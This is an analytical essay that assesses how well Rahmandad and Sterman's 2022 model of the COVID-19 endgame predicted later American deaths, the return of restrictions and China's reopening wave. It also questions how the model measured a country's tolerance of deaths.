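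These cuts would also reduce deaths, so neither country would stay at exactly 1.07. Let $f_0$ be the death rate without precautions and $f$ the rate at which deaths eventually settle. In the steady state $R$ is 1, so the susceptible share is $(1+\alpha f)/R_0$. Deaths are proportional to the share of people who are infected or immune, which gives

$$\frac{f}{f_0}=\frac{1-(1+\alpha f)/R_0}{1-1/R_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{f_0}{1+\dfrac{\alpha f_0}{R_0-1}}.$$

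| Responsiveness $\alpha$ | Cut in transmission at 1.07 deaths | Deaths per million per day after settling | Cut in transmission after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.04 | 9% |
| 1 | 52% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.29 | 74% |

The most responsive country avoids almost three quarters of the deaths, but it has to keep transmission about three quarters below normal indefinitely. In 2020 such a country could expect a vaccine to end the need for this. By late 2022 most people who wanted a vaccine had received one, and it could only hope for better vaccines, better treatments or a milder virus. MIT Sloan described a similar choice between keeping NPIs while waiting for such improvements and dropping them and accepting more deaths.

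These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. The 93-country model had many more parts, and its values of $\alpha$ came from each country's data.

### Were most countries ready?

The published abstract and the MIT Sloan press release contradict each other on the main question, whether most nations could eliminate all NPIs without exceeding the death rates they seemed willing to tolerate. In the abstract, Rahmandad and Sterman conclude that most could not yet do so. MIT Sloan wrote that more than half seemed willing to tolerate the death rates that would probably follow.

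The two statements could both be true if they used different thresholds for readiness. The response to deaths is gradual, so someone has to choose how large a reduction in transmission means a country is not ready. At 1.07 deaths per million per day, a country with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would reduce transmission by about 35%, so it would be ready under a 50% threshold but not under a 10% one. Neither text gives a threshold. The release may instead describe where countries were heading, since it also says that all communities will eventually reach a new normal but many may not be there yet. Or the release may be mistaken.

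The abstract is safer to rely on because it is part of the paper itself. The 2020 estimates also weakly support it. Even the death rate at the 90th percentile of countries in late 2020 corresponded to an $\alpha$ of about 0.54 in the simple formula, which implies a 37% cut in transmission at 1.07 deaths. However, two more years of the pandemic may have made countries much less responsive.

The disagreement affects how to judge the projection. If most countries were already willing in 2022 to tolerate the deaths, it is no surprise that they lifted their remaining restrictions. If they were not, either the expected deaths fell afterwards or countries became more willing to tolerate them.

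### American deaths over four winters

American deaths provide the clearest test of the warning because it included a number for them. The official count covers deaths whose certificates list confirmed or presumed COVID-19 as the underlying cause or a contributing one. CDC's *Provisional COVID-19 Mortality Surveillance* estimates that the records are at least 94% complete within eight weeks.

The first winter after the announcement was the deadliest of the four. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2024) reports that 68,965 Americans died of all causes in the week ending 7 January 2023, more than in any other week that year. According to CDC's *Groups Most Impacted*, 7.8% of that week's deaths among people aged 65 and over, and 4.1% among younger adults, involved COVID-19, influenza or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common cause of chest infections.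 Since about three quarters of all deaths are among people over 65, the three viruses together were involved in roughly 680 deaths a day, and COVID-19 alone in fewer.

Deaths also soon fell below the level of the previous summer. CDC figures show that in the week ending 18 February 2023, the three viruses were involved in 4.1% of deaths among older people and a smaller share among everyone else. Even if total deaths had still been at their January peak, the three viruses would have been involved in only about 400 deaths a day. In 2023, COVID-19 was involved in 76,446 deaths, or 209 a day, compared with 245,614 in 2022.

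The next winter brought a major new variant, JN.1. In *Why are 1,500 Americans still dying from COVID every week?*, Kekatos (2024) reported 1,614 COVID-19 deaths in the week ending 9 December 2023, or 231 a day. Weekly deaths peaked in January at roughly 2,500. In 2024, COVID-19 was no longer among the ten leading causes of death, according to CBS News' *U.S. death rate drops to lowest level since 2020*.

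In the winter of 2024–25, influenza killed more Americans than COVID-19 for the first time since the pandemic began. Consultant360's *Respiratory Diseases Roundup* attributes 1.5% of American deaths in the week ending 25 January 2025 to COVID-19 and 1.7% to influenza. If total deaths were similar to those in January 2023, that would be about 150 COVID-19 deaths a day. Kekatos (2025) reported in *Why are more than 300 people in the US still dying from COVID* that the average by April was about 350 a week, or 50 a day.

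Hospital admissions alone rule out 1,000 deaths a day in 2025–26. They peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people a week, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. In a country of 340 million, that is about 970 a day. CDC's estimates for the previous season imply about one death for every 8.5 admissions, and the same ratio would give roughly 115 deaths a day at the peak.

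| Winter | COVID-19 deaths a day in the worst weeks or a typical one | How reliable the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Below about 680, worst week | Upper limit, because it includes influenza and RSV |
| 2023–24 | About 360, worst week | Approximate official count |
| 2024–25 | About 150, late January | Estimate from the share of all deaths |
| 2025–26 | About 115, worst week | Estimate from hospital admissions |

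Unrecorded deaths cannot explain a gap this large. Silk, Prill and colleagues, in *Respiratory Virus Activity*, counted 34,981 recorded COVID-19 deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, an average of 96 a day. Using models that allow for unrecorded deaths, they estimated 34,000 to 53,000 deaths between October 2024 and early July 2025. The upper figure is about 190 a day. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in a later *Mortality in the United States*, found that the country's age-adjusted death rate from all causes in 2025 was the lowest ever recorded, which is also hard to reconcile with a much larger number of unrecorded COVID-19 deaths.

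MIT Sloan wrote only that deaths "could exceed" 1,000 a day, so the warning was not a central forecast. But MIT Sloan gave no probability, and its lower claim, that deaths would stay at or above the summer level, proved wrong within five months. A constant forecast of 475 deaths a day from September 2022 would have been closer than 1,000 to the actual number in the worst week of each of these winters, though it too would have been much too high after the first winter.

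### Whether NPIs returned

In the conference abstract, Rahmandad and Sterman projected that high infection rates would lead most nations to reimpose NPIs. The published abstract omits this projection and refers more cautiously to reinfections, hospitalisations and deaths "complicating the emergence of a new normal in many nations".

The stronger prediction did not come true for general restrictions. Governments did not return to lockdowns or lasting limits on gatherings, and the rules that came back were mostly narrow. New York City's public hospitals, for example, reintroduced masks in certain areas during the winter of 2023–24. Silk and colleagues' advice for the United States consists of vaccination, washing hands, cleaning surfaces, better ventilation, and staying home when sick.

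Voluntary precautions are harder to check. Some people still wear masks or avoid visiting older relatives when they have a cough, and these actions count as NPIs in the model. A small voluntary response to each wave could have continued without anyone measuring it, so the record doesn't show that responsiveness fell to zero.

Rahmandad and Sterman correctly predicted that waves would continue. In the 2024–25 US season, the share of positive tests peaked at 17.9% in August and again at 6.7% in January. The following year also had a summer and a winter wave. But they wrongly expected these waves to bring back restrictions, as the waves of the first two years had.

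### China and the other low-death countries

China eased its zero-COVID rules slightly on 11 November 2022 and abandoned most of them on 7 December, less than three months after MIT Sloan's announcement. About 90% of people in mainland China then caught the virus, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The wave was over by February. China's disease-control agency reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospital between 9 December and 30 January, far below independent estimates of total deaths.

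Fung and colleagues reviewed four national estimates of excess deaths:

| Data | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches about mourning and funerals | December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries, for city residents only | December and January | 917,000 |
| A survey that asked about deaths in the family | December and January | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and web searches, for people aged 30 and over | December and January | 1.87 million |

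None of these studies had access to national death records, and Fung and colleagues judged all four to have a high risk of bias. The last estimate has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 4.43 million. Fewer people than usual may have died during the zero-COVID years, so using those years as the baseline would inflate estimates of excess deaths.

Two studies with better data used official death records from Shanghai. A town of 66,703 people had 317 deaths in two months, compared with the 125 the researchers expected. A district had 20,990 deaths in about two and a half months, compared with an expected 7,651. These increases are larger than any of the national studies found, which gives some support to the higher estimates, but two parts of one city may not represent the country. In *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated the epidemic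 and estimated 1.41 million COVID-19 deaths, within the range of the national studies.

Rahmandad was therefore right about the direction, and others had already estimated the size. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, the study with the highest estimate, cites a projection by the analytics company Airfinity of 1.3 to 2.1 million deaths if the government ended the policy abruptly. A model that Cai and colleagues published in May 2022 projected 1.55 million deaths over six months. Both projections assumed a reopening, so their accuracy did not depend on predicting its date.

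If 90% of China's 1.41 billion people caught the virus, the four national estimates imply an IFR of roughly 0.06% to 0.15%. This range is well below the 0.51% estimated for the 92 countries in 2020, and roughly in line with the order-of-magnitude fall that Rahmandad and Sterman described. But China had much less immunity from infection than most countries, and its main vaccines were less effective against Omicron. Before Omicron, two doses of CoronaVac, one of those vaccines, reduced deaths by 55% among people aged 80 and over. The government did not approve foreign mRNA vaccines for general use.

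China's behaviour is much harder to reconcile with a fixed tolerance for deaths. The four estimates imply an average of 6 to 21 deaths per million per day over the wave, and even the official hospital deaths average 1.1. If a strict country has an $\alpha$ of 10, it would cut transmission by 91% at the official figure and by more than 98% at the others, yet the Chinese government did not restore its restrictions.

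A delay in perceiving the risk can't explain this. With the average delay of 38 days from the 92-country model, four days at 10 deaths per million per day would raise perceived risk to about 1, enough for a 91% cut when $\alpha$ is 10. Many people probably did stay at home for a time because they were ill or afraid, but a 91% cut would have stopped the virus long before it reached nine tenths of the population.

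The long delay before reopening may still have saved lives. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the study of web searches, estimates about 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. After subtracting deaths in the reopening wave, it estimates that the delay saved about 767,000 lives. This figure is very uncertain because the method assumes that searches about funerals kept the same relationship to deaths throughout.

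The other countries on Rahmandad's list reopened in stages. South Korea ended most distancing rules in April 2022, New Zealand dropped most of its remaining restrictions that September, and Australia ended compulsory isolation in October. Japan stopped treating COVID-19 as a special category of disease in May 2023. All four recorded more COVID-19 deaths in 2022 than in 2020 and 2021 combined, which fits the projection. But much of this increase came before September 2022, so Rahmandad was partly describing a rise that had already begun. These countries had once imposed restrictions at very low death rates but kept relaxing them at higher ones, which suggests that their responsiveness had fallen too.

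### Why fewer Americans died than projected

Lower responsiveness cannot explain the low American death toll, although it explains China's reopening. If Americans had become less careful than in the past, deaths should have been higher than projected. There is little sign that they became more careful, which could explain the difference. Kekatos reported that by 5 January 2024 only 19.4% of adults and 38% of people aged 65 and over had received the updated vaccine. People who skipped it are unlikely to have cut their contacts sharply instead.

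The remaining possibilities are fewer infections and a lower IFR. In September 2022, about 475 Americans were dying a day. At an IFR of 0.05%, that implies 950,000 infections a day, or about one per person per year. From July 2024 to June 2025, recorded deaths averaged 96 a day, about a fifth as many. If people caught the virus as often as before, the IFR must have fallen to 0.01%, but if the IFR stayed the same, people must have caught it about once every five years.

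In the steady-state formula with an $R_0$ of 5, the second explanation would require protection against infection to last about four years. The studies of Omicron reinfections found that protection waned much faster, so a lower IFR probably explains more of the decline. Protection against severe disease lasted longer, and some newer variants may also have been milder.

Fewer infections may still have contributed. Silk and colleagues estimate only 10.4 to 16.7 million COVID-19 illnesses from October 2024 to early July 2025, equivalent to 3% to 5% of the population. This estimate cannot separate the two explanations, because an infection without symptoms is not an illness and many mild infections are easy to mistake for a cold.

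Luck with variants helped keep deaths down in some years. The 2024–25 season was the first in which no new strain replaced the previous one, since all the viruses that laboratories sequenced were descendants of JN.1. But the absence of a major new variant cannot explain the winter of 2023–24, when JN.1 spread quickly and accounted for 61.6% of cases by early January, yet deaths reached only about a third of the 1,000 a day in the warning.

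Forecasters with much more recent data also overestimated later waves. In CDC's two scenarios for 2024–25, weekly hospital admissions peaked at 7.2 to 9.7 and 4.2 to 5.8 per 100,000 people. The actual peak was 4.2, which CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* attributes to immunity from a large summer wave. CDC expected the 2025–26 peak to be similar to or higher than the 2024–25 peak, but it was less than half as high. The agency lists possible reasons, including another summer wave, slower immune escape, milder variants, more varied immunity and less reporting, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

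Rahmandad and Sterman's scenario assumed that Americans would keep responding as they had before. Nobody measured the response well enough after 2022 to say whether they did. If Americans became less responsive, this scenario error hid part of the model error. More people died than would have under the assumed response, so the model must have overestimated deaths by even more than the gap between projected and actual deaths.

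The projection was inaccurate about the number of American deaths and the return of restrictions, the two claims that are easiest to check. It was more accurate about how the endgame unfolded. The virus did not disappear, reinfections came in waves, and countries that had kept deaths low saw large increases when they reopened. But an informed reader could have expected all of this by September 2022 without a 93-country model. The model's distinctive contribution was its measure of tolerance, so much of its value depends on whether that measure is sound.

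### What past behaviour reveals about tolerance

A country's COVID-19 death rate in 2020 depended both on how many deaths its people would accept and on what they could do to prevent them. A labourer in Bangladesh who kept going to work because they could not afford to lose a day's pay may have been as frightened as an office worker in New Zealand who stayed at home. Fitting $\alpha$ to deaths counts this financial constraint as greater tolerance of deaths.

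*Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* (Lim, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Rahmandad co-authored, addresses part of this problem. Deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold between countries in the first two years, although most countries adopted similar NPIs. Policy strictness, national income and age explained only a small fraction of the variation. Lim and colleagues instead emphasise responsiveness and culture. Their findings make it less likely that $\alpha$ is just a proxy for wealth, but strong responsiveness could still reflect trust in government, good testing or habits such as wearing masks, rather than an unwillingness to accept deaths.

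Avoiding deaths also became harder. When everyone is susceptible, a country needs to cut transmission by two thirds to hold $R$ at 1 if $R_0$ is 3, but by 90% if $R_0$ is 10. In the SEIRb equation, a country with an $\alpha$ of 10 makes the larger cut as soon as deaths reach 0.9 per million per day, however burdensome it is. A real government may decide that the larger cut is too expensive or no longer works, and give up. Rahmandad himself said that Omicron had made NPIs more costly, but a tolerance estimated when precautions were less burdensome does not show how a country will behave when they become more so.

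People may also care about who is dying. The share of Americans whose deaths involved COVID-19 who were 65 or older rose from about 79% in 2022 to 88% between July 2024 and June 2025. Jeffrey Kahn, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Los Angeles Times in the spring of 2022 that it matters greatly which part of the population a disease affects. If younger adults worry less about a disease that mainly kills older people, the same number of deaths will produce a weaker response.

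Opinion polls are a more direct but imperfect measure. In mid-March 2022, 64% of Americans wanted to lift all COVID-19 restrictions, up from 44% in early February. Daily deaths had peaked around the time of the first poll and had since fallen by more than 75%, so the change fits a model in which people relax as deaths fall. But 626 people a day were still dying when the newspaper reported these results, and someone may want to end mask rules because they think the rules do little good, without finding that many deaths acceptable.

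Twenty-three American public health specialists proposed a much lower acceptable limit of 165 deaths a day, or 60,225 a year, for COVID-19, influenza, RSV and other respiratory viruses combined. Michael Osterholm, one of the 23, said there was "no magic" to the figure, which the group had chosen to keep hospitals from becoming overwhelmed. The group also proposed "circuit breakers", such as renewed mask mandates and limits on gatherings, if indicators rose too high.

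The United States probably exceeded the annual limit in 2024–25, when COVID-19 was much less deadly. Silk and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 34,000 to 53,000 people that season and RSV killed 10,000 to 23,000. Before the season ended, CBS News reported a CDC estimate of 13,000 to 65,000 influenza deaths. Together, these ranges add up to 57,000 to 141,000 deaths, but the country did not bring back general mask mandates or limits on gatherings.

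A country's past response is still useful evidence of what it might do next, especially over a few months in which the virus, the available precautions and the people at risk stay much the same. Over several years, a modeller would need to let responsiveness change with how burdensome precautions are and how long people have lived with them. The group's earlier model accounted for duration through adherence fatigue. To help account for burden, researchers could ask people which precautions they would take at a given level of risk, and repeat the survey as conditions change. This would give modellers a measure of tolerance that did not come from the same death counts they were trying to predict.
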